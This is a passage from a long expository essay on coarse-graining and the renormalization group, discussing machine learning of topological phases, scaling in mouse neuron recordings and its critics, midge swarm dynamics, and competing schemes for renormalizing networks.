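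For L = 1,024, this procedure reduces about 2.1 billion qubits to 4,094. But the number of variables per site roughly doubles at each step instead of approaching a constant. A fixed point of the usual kind would leave the same number of variables regardless of system size.

Loop observables don't help with Haah's code as they did with the earlier models. In the toric code, a string of operations can carry an excitation from one place to another, but *Neural Quantum State Study of Fracton Models* (2024) notes that Haah's code has no string-like operators that can move its excitations. According to *Fractons* (2018), the entropy of fracton models such as Haah's code generally has a non-local term that grows in proportion to the size of the region, instead of a constant. *Generalized Haah Codes and Fracton Models* (2019) calls it an open question in what sense Haah's models represent topological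 phases at all. Each grid has a definite number of ground states, but physicists have yet to agree on the right macroscopic description.

### What networks learn from topological phases

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained networks on labelled snapshots of the two-dimensional Ising gauge theory to distinguish zero temperature from infinite temperature. A network that connected every unit to every spin did no better than guessing, but a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the grid, classified all 10,000 test snapshots correctly.

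They then tested the network on altered snapshots, including some that kept most of the squares intact but disrupted the large loops. They concluded that it relied only on whether individual squares had the right product. This was enough for the task, because at infinite temperature about half of the squares have a product of −1. On a 16 × 16 grid, the chance that none of them does is 2<sup>−255</sup>. Wegner shows that this model has no phase transition in two dimensions at any temperature above zero. The network had learned a reliable sign of zero temperature rather than the topological order.

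*Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* (2025) takes the first network's failure as evidence that the spatial structure of convolutional layers can be essential. The two-by-two filters here were just large enough to check a square. A network can also learn a truly non-local quantity. *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters* (2017) analyzed a network for a gauge theory from particle physics and recovered the formula for the Polyakov loop, a product along a line that wraps around the lattice. The paper leaves open how to extract an order parameter that can't be reduced to a nearly local one.

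In *Identifying topological order via unsupervised machine learning*, Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer (2018) used unlabelled snapshots of the XY model, in which each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in a plane. On a torus, the arrows can turn through one or more full circles along a loop around the torus. The number of turns, called the winding number, can't change through small, smooth rotations of the arrows. It is hard to detect by comparing snapshots site by site, because two snapshots with the same winding number can differ as much as two with different ones. However, snapshots with the same winding number can be connected by a chain of small changes.

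Their method, a diffusion map, follows a random walk that mostly hops between similar snapshots. If the walk can't move between groups of snapshots, the matrix of hopping probabilities has one eigenvalue of 1 for each group. The researchers used 500 snapshots for each of five winding numbers, on a 32 × 32 grid. Below the transition, the method found five groups and sorted every snapshot correctly. They estimated the transition temperature from the point where the sorting failed and got 0.90 ± 0.05, in units of the coupling J, close to the known value of 0.89.

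The researchers did not give the method the winding numbers, but they deliberately included arrangements with all five in the data. An arrangement that winds once has about 20J more energy than one that doesn't wind, so ordinary thermal sampling at a temperature of 0.3J would practically never produce it. They also chose a measure of similarity that treats small rotations as small changes. Choosing such a measure is harder when different descriptions represent the same physical state. In *Classifying topological neural network quantum states via diffusion maps*, Teng, Sachdev and Scheurer (2023) extended the method to the toric code and warned that such redundancies need careful treatment.

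More recent experiments let the learner use a larger class of observables. *Quantum circuit complexity and unsupervised machine learning of topological order* (2025) separated the toric code's ground state from random product states, which have no entanglement. It compared a similarity measure based on the overlap between quantum states with one based on entanglement. Both worked, but the entanglement-based measure held up better after random two-qubit operations had scrambled both kinds of state. The scrambled version is the more informative test, because any method that can detect entanglement can easily separate the unscrambled states.

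In *Machine Learning Topological Order from Defect Partition Functions*, Bitaghsir Fadafan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained restricted Boltzmann machines on critical Ising magnets on a torus. They took the square root of each learned probability as the amplitude of a quantum state, and recovered the expected modular S-matrix from the overlaps between these states. This matrix is a table that describes how the particle types of a topological phase behave when they circle one another. The researchers had sampled the magnets sector by sector, so the non-local distinctions were already in the training data.

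## Measurements on neurons and animal groups

Nobody can write down a Hamiltonian for a mouse's brain or a swarm of midges, so methods that start from an energy function can't be applied to them. But a long recording of a living system resembles a set of simulated samples, and physicists have tried to coarse-grain such recordings directly. They found scaling in neurons but had no theory to explain it. For swarms, they calculated an exponent from a theory and compared it with measurements.

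### Pairing neurons by correlation

*Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation and memory. A mouse with its head held still ran on a styrofoam ball to move along a virtual corridor. Its neurons contained a protein that glows when they are active, and a microscope filmed 1,485 of them for 40 minutes at 30 frames a second. The team marked each neuron as on (1) or off (0) in every frame. Almost all the neurons were on less than 10 percent of the time.

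The coarse-graining begins with the correlation between every two cells. The two most correlated cells form a pair, then the two most correlated of those remaining, and so on. Adding up the activity within each pair gives 742 new variables, which are then paired and summed in the same way. After k rounds, each variable is the summed activity of a cluster of K = 2<sup>k</sup> cells, and after eight rounds five clusters of 256 cells remain. An earlier paper by the same team, *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (2018), uses the continuous brightness of each cell instead. It also normalizes after every addition, so that each variable has an average of 1 when it is active.

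This procedure is now known as the phenomenological renormalization group. It follows how the statistics of the clusters change with K, and in three mice they changed approximately as powers of K:

| Quantity | Mouse 1 | Mouse 2 | Mouse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of a cluster's activity (power of K) | 1.40 ± 0.06 | 1.56 ± 0.03 | 1.73 ± 0.11 |
| Minus the logarithm of the probability of silence (power of K) | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |
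| Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (power of K/rank) | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |
| Correlation time (power of K) | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.12 |

For the variance, the power would be 1 if the cells were independent and 2 if they were identical. With a power of 1.4, a cluster of 256 cells has about 2,400 times the variance of one cell, compared with 256 times for independent cells and 65,536 times for identical ones. A little algebra shows what a constant power means. Adding two clusters with equal variances and a correlation of c multiplies the variance by 2(1 + c). This equals 2<sup>1.4</sup> if c is 0.32, so partners are about equally correlated at every level, from single cells to clusters of 128. If correlations were confined to small groups, c would fall toward zero as the clusters outgrew them. (For blocks of K spins in the critical two-dimensional Ising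 model, the corresponding power is 15/8.)

A cluster is silent when all its cells are off. Suppose each cell is off 98 percent of the time. If the cells were independent, a cluster of 256 would be silent in 0.6 percent of frames. If the negative logarithm of the probability of silence instead grew as the cluster size to the power 0.88, the cluster would be silent in 7 percent of frames.

The covariance matrix shows how much each pair of cells in a cluster varies together. Its eigenvalues, ranked from largest to smallest, are the variances of the separate patterns of joint activity. In the first mouse, the tenth pattern had about a fifth of the variance of the first. The eigenvalues for clusters of different sizes follow the same curve when plotted against rank divided by cluster size, K, but the power law extends over little more than a factor of ten.

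Larger clusters also change more slowly, but the evidence that correlation time follows a power law in cluster size is fairly weak. With an exponent of 0.16, the correlation time only slightly more than doubles as clusters grow from 2 cells to 256, and many other curves would fit such a small change.

The last test concerns the distribution of the clusters' activity. Sums of many weakly correlated variables approach a Gaussian distribution, but the clusters' activity did not. When a cluster was active, the distribution of its activity approached an exponential one. The team also tried the analogue of removing short wavelengths by keeping only the patterns with the largest variance. As they reduced the number of patterns from about 93 to 12, the distribution hardly changed and remained far from Gaussian. Meshulam and colleagues take this as a hint that a non-Gaussian fixed point describes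 the network, but they are cautious because 40 minutes of recording contain at most a few thousand independent samples, which is not many for 1,485 cells.

In a control, shifting each cell's record by a random amount of time destroyed the real correlations between cells. The powers for variance and silence were then close to 1, and the distribution became Gaussian. A simulated network with random connections didn't scale either. So the procedure doesn't produce the result automatically, and not every network shows it.

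Most of the exponents agree between mice to within their errors, but those for the variance differ by about twice as much as the errors suggest. The exponent for silence looks the most reproducible, ranging from 0.86 to 0.89, but the important quantity is its distance from 1, which varies proportionally more, from 0.11 to 0.14.

### What correlation in place of distance assumes

Pairing cells in the hippocampus by correlation gives different blocks from pairing them by position, whereas in a magnet the two methods give much the same blocks because the most correlated spins are usually neighbors. In the first round, 21 percent of the hippocampal cells were paired with their nearest neighbor, and roughly half had a partner within two typical cell spacings. But the cells in clusters of 16 were almost as scattered as cells chosen at random. A neuron's branches can reach more than a tenth of a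 millimeter, and the field of view was only half a millimeter wide, so physical distance is a weak predictor of which cells affect each other.

Grouping cells by correlation assumes that cells that are active together are close in the sense that matters to the network. Two cells can be active together because one drives the other or because both receive the same signal from elsewhere, and the procedure treats these cases alike. It would never pair two cells that strongly inhibit each other, even though they interact. Because the procedure selects high correlations before it adds any activity together, a variance that grows faster than the number of cells, K, is not surprising in itself, but it is surprising that the variance keeps growing at the same rate.

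### Scaling without a critical point

To check the method on a system with a known critical point, Nicoletti, Suweis and Maritan (2020), in *Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group*, used the contact process, a simple model of spreading activity. Each active site switches off at a fixed rate, and each inactive site switches on at a rate proportional to the fraction of its neighbors that are active. Activity dies out below a critical spreading rate and can continue above it.

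At the critical rate, a grid of 1,600 sites showed every kind of scaling, with an eigenvalue exponent of 0.63 ± 0.02, near the theoretical value of about 0.6. When Nicoletti and colleagues raised the rate by 10 percent, the eigenvalues and correlation times no longer scaled convincingly, and the distribution became Gaussian. But the variance and the probability of silence still followed power laws, with exponents between those of the critical system and those of independent sites. These two exponents are therefore the weakest evidence that a system is critical, although they are the most precisely measured in the mouse.

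The shape of the distribution can also mislead. In another model by Nicoletti and colleagues, the cells don't interact. At each moment they all have the same probability of being active, which changes at random between 0 and 1. Keeping only the strongest patterns gives a non-Gaussian distribution, even though the model isn't critical. The variance, however, doesn't follow a single power law. Any two cells have a correlation of 1/3, so the first doubling gives a power of 1.4, as in the first mouse. The next three doublings give 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8, because the cells' separate noise averages out and the shared signal increasingly dominates. Nicoletti and colleagues conclude that these tests are necessary but not sufficient for criticality, and that one should check all of them.

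*The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha, 2025) describes another source of false signals. Researchers usually divide a recording of nerve impulses into short time bins and mark a cell as on if it fires at least once in a bin. Bins of 25 milliseconds are nearly all empty in a quiet network, and bins of 120 milliseconds are nearly all full in a very active one. Either way, the distribution has a sharp peak that looks like a departure from Gaussian behavior. Nascimento and colleagues made the bins proportional to the average time between a cell's impulses. In two models of spiking neurons, the method then detected scaling only close to the critical point.

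That supports interpreting the mouse data as a sign of criticality, as long as the brain resembles these models. In both models, activity spreads from neuron to neuron, so they don't test whether the correlations come from outside the recorded cells.

### The hidden-input explanation

Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, simulated 1,024 neurons with no connections between them. Ten hidden signals, all fluctuating at random on the same timescale, influenced every neuron with strengths that Morrell and colleagues also drew at random. The signals could stand for things like arousal or the position of the head, which affect neurons but which the experiment did not measure. Half of the simulated neurons also responded to the animal's location. The team then applied the same coarse-graining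 as for the mouse:

| Exponent | Simulation | First mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.37 ± 0.01 | 1.40 ± 0.06 |
| Silence | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.01 |
| Eigenvalues | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.06 |
| Correlation time | 0.27 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |

The distribution also approached a non-Gaussian form with a sharp peak and a long tail, as in the mouse. Morrell and colleagues describe the agreement as within experimental error, which is true of the variance and the eigenvalues. The simulated correlation time agrees with the average over the three mice (0.22, with a spread of 0.10) but not with the first mouse alone, and the exponent for silence is lower than in any of the three. Still, the simulation comes close for a model in which no neuron affects any other.

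The scaling appeared over a broad range of settings without fine-tuning, as long as there were at least five hidden signals, they influenced at least half of the neurons, and the neurons were mostly silent. It disappeared when location was the only shared influence. Morrell and colleagues therefore predict that cells known for responding to location also respond to something else. They expect the same signatures in any sparsely active system, including social systems, that is driven by a few changing influences. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2023) extends the explanation to neuronal avalanches, the bursts of activity that earlier researchers had taken as evidence that the brain operates near a critical point.

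Meshulam and Bialek, who were both on the team that analyzed the mouse recordings, reply to these criticisms in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024). They argue, among other things, that hidden inputs and interactions are not true alternatives, because an Ising model with pairwise couplings is mathematically equivalent to a set of non-interacting spins that respond to fluctuating fields. The magnetization could even be called a hidden variable, although it comes from the spins themselves. The hidden-input explanation is therefore distinctive only if the inputs are few or come from outside the network.

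The outside inputs that researchers can identify have not been enough to explain the measurements. In the hippocampus, the natural candidate is the mouse's location. Meshulam and colleagues simulated cells that responded to location exactly as the real ones did but were otherwise independent. The variance in the simulation deviated above and below the best power law, with a break at around 18 cells, roughly the number whose preferred locations overlap. In the retina, the natural candidate is the image. If it explained all the correlations between cells, they should vanish when one compares the same moment in repeated showings of a film, but for many pairs they don't.

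Meshulam and Bialek also argue that scaling in hidden-input models is only approximate, since a small number of inputs leaves a gap in the eigenvalues for typical settings, and they see no reason why such models should give the same exponents in different animals. I find the second argument stronger, but less strong than it sounds, because mice running in the same virtual corridor may well share the same few influences, such as arousal and running speed, and Morrell and colleagues found similar exponents over a range of model settings.

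The dispute affects which macro-variables one should use. If a few shared signals drive the cells, the current values of those signals summarize the population best, and a cluster's summed activity is only a noisy mixture of them. If the network is at a fixed point, no short list of variables is enough, because there is structure at every scale. The exponents measured so far fit both descriptions fairly well, so we can't use them to decide which summary is right for the brain.

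### Critical models of ordinary recordings

Meshulam and Bialek have another reason to think that networks of neurons are near a critical point. When researchers fit the simplest statistical model that reproduces the measured activity and correlations, the model's parameters tend to lie close to a phase transition.

Carcamo and Lynn (2026), in *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, explain why this can happen without any tuning. They reduced each of 146 mouse recordings to its average activity and total correlation, and fitted a model in which every neuron is coupled equally to every other. Total correlation varied by nearly a factor of a hundred across the recordings, yet all the fitted models were close to a phase transition.

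Near a transition, a slight change in the couplings produces a large change in activity. A wide range of measurements therefore corresponds to a narrow range of couplings, which narrows further as the number of neurons grows. Carcamo and Lynn show that, as the number of neurons increased, the fitted models would approach the transition even if the measured values stayed the same. In samples of 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons from the real recordings, the models moved toward the transition as expected.

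The neurons must still be correlated, since models fitted to shuffled recordings were not critical. The transition is a sudden jump between mostly silent and mostly active states, rather than a critical point like the Ising model's. Carcamo and Lynn did no coarse-graining, so their result does not change the measured exponents. But it makes the nearly critical models much less surprising, so those models give somewhat less support to the fixed-point interpretation.

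### Other brains

If the exponents belong to a universality class, they should be the same in networks with different details. Meshulam and Bialek review two large comparisons. Morales and colleagues (2023) found all the kinds of scaling in sixteen regions of the mouse brain, using electrodes instead of fluorescence. Munn and colleagues (2024) compared recordings from a worm, a fruit fly, zebrafish, mice and macaques. The variance scaled similarly in all of them, over ranges of cluster size spanning factors of 100 to 100,000. The worm is especially interesting because its neurons produce slow, graded signals instead of impulses.

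Meshulam and Bialek call this apparent universality "tantalizing". However, they show the comparison for the variance, which disagreed most among the three mice and kept scaling in the contact process away from its critical point. A similar exponent in five species is therefore weaker evidence of a shared fixed point than a full set of matching exponents would be. *Fast renormalizing the structures and dynamics of ultra-large systems* (2024) adds a comparison of correlation times. With another coarse-graining method, the exponents for a whole zebrafish brain were close to those of the mouse and different from those of a contact process on a grid.

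The scaling may also depend on the animal's state. Nascimento and colleagues cite work on anesthetized rats in which it varied with the state of the brain, and other work that links signs of criticality to performance. If the exponents change as the same brain changes state, they describe its current activity rather than its network of cells.

Physicists have measured scaling in some ordinary materials over a factor of a million, with errors below one percent. They can also heat or cool a material through its critical point, but nobody has a comparable control for a living brain. Meshulam and Bialek expect recordings of about a million neurons to show whether the scaling seen in neurons continues or breaks down at larger sizes.

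### Flocks and swarms

Flocks and swarms are easier to renormalize than brains. The animals mostly respond to others nearby, and there is usually no preferred horizontal direction, so physicists can use locality and symmetry to decide what a theory should contain.

In 1995 John Toner and Yuhai Tu did this for flocks. They ignored individual birds and treated the flock as a fluid with a velocity **v** at each point. Leaving out some terms of similar form, their equation is

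$$\frac{\partial \mathbf v}{\partial t} + \lambda(\mathbf v\cdot\nabla)\mathbf v = (a - b\,|\mathbf v|^2)\,\mathbf v + D\nabla^2\mathbf v - \nabla P + \mathbf f.$$

The term with a and b pulls each bird toward a preferred speed. The term with D aligns it with its neighbors, the pressure P resists crowding, and **f** stands for random errors. The term with λ describes how moving birds carry their velocity with them. In an ordinary fluid λ must be 1, since the laws are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. Birds fly relative to the air, which singles out one state of motion, so λ can take other values.

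Toner and Tu used the renormalization group to find which terms matter over long distances. They found that the motion of the birds is relevant in fewer than four dimensions. In a two-dimensional magnet with short-range couplings and spins that can point in any direction, heat always destroys a common direction over long enough distances, but a two-dimensional flock can keep one because birds that move relative to one another meet new neighbors and spread information about direction faster. Later simulations confirmed this picture but gave exponents different from those Toner and Tu had conjectured.

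Long-range correlations alone don't show that a flock is critical. Meshulam and Bialek point out that such correlations also arise whenever a group picks one common direction but could equally well have picked another, because little opposes gradual turns. Midge swarms are a better test because the insects hover over a landmark without a common direction.

Andrea Cavagna and colleagues filmed such swarms and measured how long fluctuations in velocity last. They found that this time grows as the correlation length raised to a power z. In *Natural swarms in 3.99 dimensions* (2023), they calculated z with the renormalization group. Their theory includes both activity (the insects move and so change neighbors) and inertia (an insect that has begun to turn tends to keep turning). The title refers to the method, which starts just below four dimensions, where the calculation is easy, and extrapolates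 to three.

| | z | Increase in duration when the correlation length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Theory with neither ingredient | about 2 | 4.0 times |
| Theory with activity only | 1.73 | 3.3 times |
| Theory with inertia only | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Theory with both | 1.35 | 2.5 times |
| Measured in swarms | 1.37 ± 0.11 | 2.6 times |

Simulations with both inertia and activity gave z = 1.35 ± 0.04. The theory has no free parameter that could be adjusted to bring z closer to the measurement, which makes the agreement more impressive than a fitted power law. The measurement clearly disagrees with the theories without inertia. It is weaker evidence for activity, because the prediction with inertia but without activity, z = 1.5, is only slightly more than one error bar away.

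The prediction wasn't blind either, because in 2017 the same group had estimated z at about 1 and seen signs of inertia in the data, which was a reason to include inertia in the theory. The calculation also treats the swarm as an incompressible fluid and keeps only the first correction below four dimensions. This is still a much stricter test than any applied to the neural data, because the theory could have given the wrong number.

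### Which variables the methods found

Neither line of work found its basic macro-variable the way Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network found the electric field of the dimers. The physicists who studied flocks and swarms started from velocity because animals in a group visibly respond to it. They then used the renormalization group to determine which other quantities matter, and in swarms one of these was the tendency to keep turning. Velocity clearly matters to a bird that has to stay with its flock. It is harder to see why the value of z would matter to a midge, except that it affects how quickly a disturbance dies away in a large swarm.

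With neurons, the researchers chose to describe each cell by its activity and combine cells by adding their activities. The data determined which cells went together and how the sums behaved. Meshulam and colleagues say there is presumably no single best way to coarse-grain neurons. They suggest that another rule might preserve information about what the animal senses, what it does or what the network will do next. Each of these would be a different relevance variable and might lead to a different summary of the same cells.

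A mouse's location is one variable that certainly matters to it. Just under half of the recorded neurons were place cells, which are active only when the mouse is in a particular part of the corridor. The first round of pairing tended to join place cells with nearby preferred locations, and after several rounds nearly every cluster responded to a particular part of the corridor. This is partly expected, since a random cluster of eight would contain three or four place cells. But the preferred locations within each real cluster were close together, while those in a random cluster would be scattered along the corridor.

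The procedure therefore preserved information about location, even though nothing in it specified location. The researchers already knew where the mouse was and used this to sort the clusters, so the procedure did not discover location. The simulation of independent place cells showed that location does not explain the scaling either. Meshulam and colleagues suggest that the scaling may be most useful to the animal because larger groups have slower rhythms, which would give the brain a range of timescales longer than those of single neurons. In these recordings, the timescales varied by only about a factor of two for the clusters, but by about a factor of ten for the separate patterns of activity.

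## Networks without spatial distance

On a grid, a block is a patch of neighboring sites, and a larger block covers a larger area. A social or metabolic network has no spatial distance, only nodes (people, molecules) and links between them. For recordings of neurons, physicists used correlation in place of distance, and for networks they have tried several other substitutes.

The number of steps between two nodes can serve as a distance, but it gives too few scales to work with. On a square grid, 84 sites lie within six steps of any given site. If everyone in a social network has ten acquaintances, and people have few acquaintances in common, six steps reach more than 600,000 people. A block only a few steps wide can therefore contain nearly the whole network. Hubs, which are nodes with far more links than most, also make block sizes uneven. A block around a hub may hold thousands of nodes,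 while a block of the same radius elsewhere holds three.

Gabrielli, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2024), in *Network Renormalization*, point out that most methods for coarse-graining networks are equivalent on a regular lattice but can contradict one another on real networks. The choice of method therefore matters for real networks, although it usually makes no difference on a magnet's regular grid. Even what counts as a node can depend on how the data were collected. For example, economic shocks spread from firm to firm, but the available records may show only flows between sectors.

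### Path lengths and hidden coordinates

Chaoming Song, Shlomo Havlin and Hernán Makse introduced box covering in 2005. One chooses a length ℓ and divides the network into as few boxes as possible, with any two nodes in a box fewer than ℓ steps apart. Each box becomes a "supernode", and two supernodes are linked if any member of one was linked to a member of the other. One can then repeat the procedure on the smaller network. *Laplacian Renormalization Group* (Caldarelli, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few rounds left the distribution of links per node unchanged in the World Wide Web and in some social, metabolic and protein networks, which led to the claim that these networks are self-similar. However, Gabrielli and colleagues note that other features, particularly the tendency of a node's neighbors to be linked to each other, did not scale in the same way.

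Geometric renormalization assumes that the nodes have positions in a hidden space. In its simplest version, every node has an angle on a circle, which represents similarity, and a popularity κ. For networks with many triangles, the probability of a link is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{d_{ij}}{\mu\,\kappa_i\kappa_j}\right)^{\beta}},$$

where d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance along the circle, μ sets the average number of links and β (above 1) sets how sharply the probability falls with distance. Two hubs that are each ten times as popular as an ordinary node are as likely to be linked as two ordinary nodes a hundredth as far apart. Long links between hubs are therefore compatible with a meaningful notion of distance.

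A program first finds the angles and popularities that best fit the observed links. Coarse-graining then cuts the circle into blocks of, say, two consecutive nodes and merges each block. Gabrielli and colleagues report that this reproduced the statistical properties of human brain networks that researchers had reconstructed from anatomical data at five resolutions. This is a real test because the method used only the finest network. The result shows that the coarse networks have the right statistics, but not that the brain has those particular groups. The method also works only if the network fits into the assumed space.

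### Diffusion as a measure of closeness

Laplacian renormalization measures closeness by the spread of heat. Heat flows along each link at a rate equal to the temperature difference between its ends. If L is the Laplacian matrix, with each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every linked pair, then after a time τ the matrix

$$K(\tau) = e^{-\tau L}$$

gives the fraction of the heat from node j that is now at node i. The rule merges two nodes once K<sub>ij</sub> is at least as large as the smaller of K<sub>ii</sub> and K<sub>jj</sub>, which are the fractions that the two nodes keep of their own heat. A longer τ generally gives larger groups.

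Another version is closer to Wilson's approach. Any distribution of heat is a sum of patterns, or modes, that fade at different rates without changing shape. This version discards the modes that fade at rates above 1/τ and then rescales time. On a lattice, the modes are ordinary waves and those that fade fastest have short wavelengths, so discarding them is the usual removal of short wavelengths.

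A network's dimension can depend on whether it is measured by path length or by diffusion. Poggialini, Villegas and colleagues (2024), in *Networks with many structural scales*, discuss "flower" networks, which grow by repeatedly replacing each link with two paths. If one path has a single link and the other has two, the number of links triples at every step, but nodes that were already linked stay one step apart. The number of nodes grows so much faster than the path lengths between them that the network has infinite dimension by that measure. But a diffusing particle's chance of being back at its starting point falls with time roughly as it would in a space of 3.17 dimensions.

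Poggialini and colleagues call a network scale-invariant if it loses entropy at a constant rate as diffusion blurs its details. By this standard, a well-known family of growing networks with hubs of all sizes is scale-invariant only when each new node adds a single link. They also find signs of scale invariance in the human brain's network, with a dimension of about 1.9, but only after removing links weaker than a threshold they had to choose.

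### Eight nodes under two rules

A small example shows how the rules can give different results. Nodes A, B and C form a triangle, and so do F, G and H. Two more nodes, D and E, connect the triangles through the chain C–D–E–F.

| Rule | Groups |
|---|---|
| Box covering, members at most one step apart | ABC, DE, FGH |
| Box covering, members at most two steps apart | ABCD, EFGH |
| Laplacian, τ between 1.05 and 3.07 | ABC, D, E, FGH |
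| Laplacian, τ above 3.07 | ABCD, EFGH |

Under the Laplacian rule, suppose one unit of heat starts on C and spreads until τ = 2. C has then kept 0.209, while A and B have 0.227 each, so all three merge. If the heat starts on D instead, D keeps 0.183 and passes 0.156 to C and 0.157 to E, too little for D to merge with either. D eventually joins C, but it never joins E directly. D and E are mirror images, so they always keep equal fractions of their own heat, and the fraction that one passes to the other approaches this value without reaching it at any finite time. Covering the network with the smallest boxes groups D and E immediately.

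Repeating the box covering makes the difference larger. The first round leaves a chain of three supernodes, and a second round with the same box size has to merge DE with one of the triangles, although nothing in the network favors either one. A single round with larger boxes splits the network evenly, so the result depends on the step size as well as the rule.

The mirror argument also applies to a ring of identical nodes, where the Laplacian rule as stated never merges anything. A small tolerance, which programs often add, would merge every neighboring pair at once. Kadanoff's blocks require choosing where the first block starts, but a magnet's large-scale physics doesn't depend on that choice. Caldarelli and colleagues concede that, as in ordinary renormalization, there is "no unique way" to form supernodes. On an irregular network, however, the choice can matter more.

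Every grouping in the table keeps each triangle together. This agreement between a rule based on steps and one based on heat is modest evidence that the triangles are real units of the network. Whether to group D and E depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the people who connect two communities has reason to group them, while someone tracing what reaches each community first has reason to keep them apart.

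### A model that accepts any grouping

Elena Garuccio, Margherita Lalli and Diego Garlaschelli avoid choosing groups at all. Their multiscale model, which Gabrielli and colleagues describe, gives each node a positive number x, called its fitness. In the simplest case, the probability of a link is

$$p_{ij} = 1 - e^{-\delta x_i x_j},$$

where δ sets the overall density of links. Suppose that one country has two firms with fitnesses 1 and 2, another has one firm with fitness 1, and δ is 0.1. The chance that no link joins the countries is e<sup>−0.1</sup> × e<sup>−0.2</sup> = e<sup>−0.3</sup>. This is exactly what the formula gives for two single nodes with fitnesses 3 and 1. The formula therefore keeps its form under any grouping, however strange, as long as fitnesses add up and two groups count as linked whenever any of their members are. It is the only nontrivial formula with this property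 if links are independent of one another.

For international trade, the researchers used each country's gross domestic product as its fitness and added a factor for geographic distance. The one remaining parameter, δ, can be fitted at a single level of aggregation. The predictions agreed well with the data when the researchers merged 183 countries into 100 units and then into 50.

This is a strong kind of scheme-independence, since the form of the law stays the same for every choice of blocks. But the model can't be used to identify the right grouping, because it would apply equally well to a random set of countries and to a continent. The researchers also supplied gross domestic product, which is additive by definition, rather than deriving it as a macro-variable from the model.

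### Which groupings preserve a random walk

Guadagnuolo, Nurisso and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of schemes in *Harmonic morphisms and dynamical invariants in network renormalization*. They imagine a walker that follows links at random from node to node, and record only its moves from one group of nodes to another. They then ask whether those moves look like a random walk on the coarse network.

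In the eight-node example, a walker that starts at D leaves the group DE toward ABC with probability 2/3. The coarse network is a chain in which DE has one neighbor on each side, so it predicts 1/2. If D and E remain separate, every prediction is exact.

Guadagnuolo and colleagues prove that the match is exact whenever each node has the same number of neighbors in every group adjacent to its own. A node with no neighbors outside its group meets this condition automatically. Their score is the fraction of nodes in each group that meet the condition, averaged over groups. The grouping ABC, DE, FGH scores 0.67, and the grouping that separates D and E scores 1.

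Three coarse-graining schemes were applied to Euro-Road, a network of European road connections. One was a neural network trained to preserve, at all diffusion times, the average fraction of heat that remains at its starting node.

| Scheme | Score at different levels of compression |
|---|---|
| Geometric | About 0.2 with 50 to 75 percent of nodes removed, above 0.8 with 99 percent removed |
| Laplacian | 0.83 with 33 percent removed, 0.73 with 84 percent, 0.77 above 90 percent |
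| Learned | Falls from 0.5 to almost 0 as compression increases |

Averages over 16 networks had the same shapes. The Laplacian scheme had the highest average score, but the ranking varied between networks. In a Facebook network, the Laplacian scheme scored almost 1 throughout and exactly 1 at τ = 1, where hubs had absorbed the nodes around them and well-balanced bridge nodes stayed separate. Geometric renormalization did well at coarse scales on road and power networks. It did not do well at any scale on a network of characters from *A Song of Ice and Fire*, which has no obvious geometry.

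Identical groupings would score the same, so the differing scores show that the schemes often group the same nodes differently. They are weaker evidence about which scheme is best. A node whose neighbors are all still unmerged meets the condition automatically, and any division into two groups scores 1, so the test itself partly accounts for high scores when few nodes have merged or few groups remain. The test also concerns diffusion, which the Laplacian scheme uses to form its groups. The learned scheme is also based on diffusion, but it was trained to preserve a quantity that gives little information about where a walker goes next.

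Kadanoff's blocks would fail this test. In a two-by-two block on a square grid, each site has one neighbor in each of two adjacent blocks and none in the other two, so every site violates the condition and the score is 0. Guadagnuolo and colleagues acknowledge that block spins don't qualify. But diffusion on the blocked grid still looks like diffusion at large distances. A low score therefore means that individual steps between groups are wrong, which need not matter to someone interested only in the largest scales.

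The same team compared five methods for detecting communities on about 50 networks, and none consistently scored best. One of them, which fits a statistical model of blocks, scored 0.04 on the Facebook network, where the other four scored above 0.96. On a power grid it scored 0.95, the highest of the five.

### Interactions among more than two nodes

A network link joins two units, but three people can work together in a way that doesn't reduce to three separate partnerships. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Simplex path integral and simplex renormalization group for high-order interactions*, extend the Laplacian approach to interactions among any number of units. For instance, their method can coarse-grain the pairs in a system according to how its triples are connected. When the network is connected and all interactions are between pairs, the method reproduces the original Laplacian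 approach.

The extension also requires the researcher to choose which sizes of interaction to examine. Gabrielli and colleagues report that, in most of the cases studied, scale invariance appears only for interactions of particular sizes. Guadagnuolo and colleagues tried diffusion among triples in three records of social contact. It preserved the random walk moderately well or better in a high school, but not in a hospital or a workplace. Someone who looked only at triples would therefore reach different conclusions about the three places than someone who looked only at pairs.

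### Whether the dynamics can select the scheme

A defender of objective groups can reply that the network's own activity should determine which groups are right. If a disease spreads through a population, the right groups are those that let us predict the disease, and the way it spreads doesn't depend on who describes it. Caldarelli and colleagues make a similar case for diffusion. They argue that the Laplacian is the natural starting point because it governs the simplest approximation to many models, including the Ising model, epidemics, opinion dynamics and synchronized oscillators.

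This reply removes some of the arbitrariness. It gives a reason not to use box covering for a process that barely depends on the shortest path, just as a magnet's surroundings gave a reason to prefer its spins to the dual ones. But "diffusion" is still ambiguous, because heat eventually spreads evenly over all nodes, whereas a random walker eventually spends a hundred times as long at a node with a hundred links as at a node with one. Poggialini and colleagues note that the two processes can reveal different structure in an irregular network, and they know of no general proof that both give it the same dimension.

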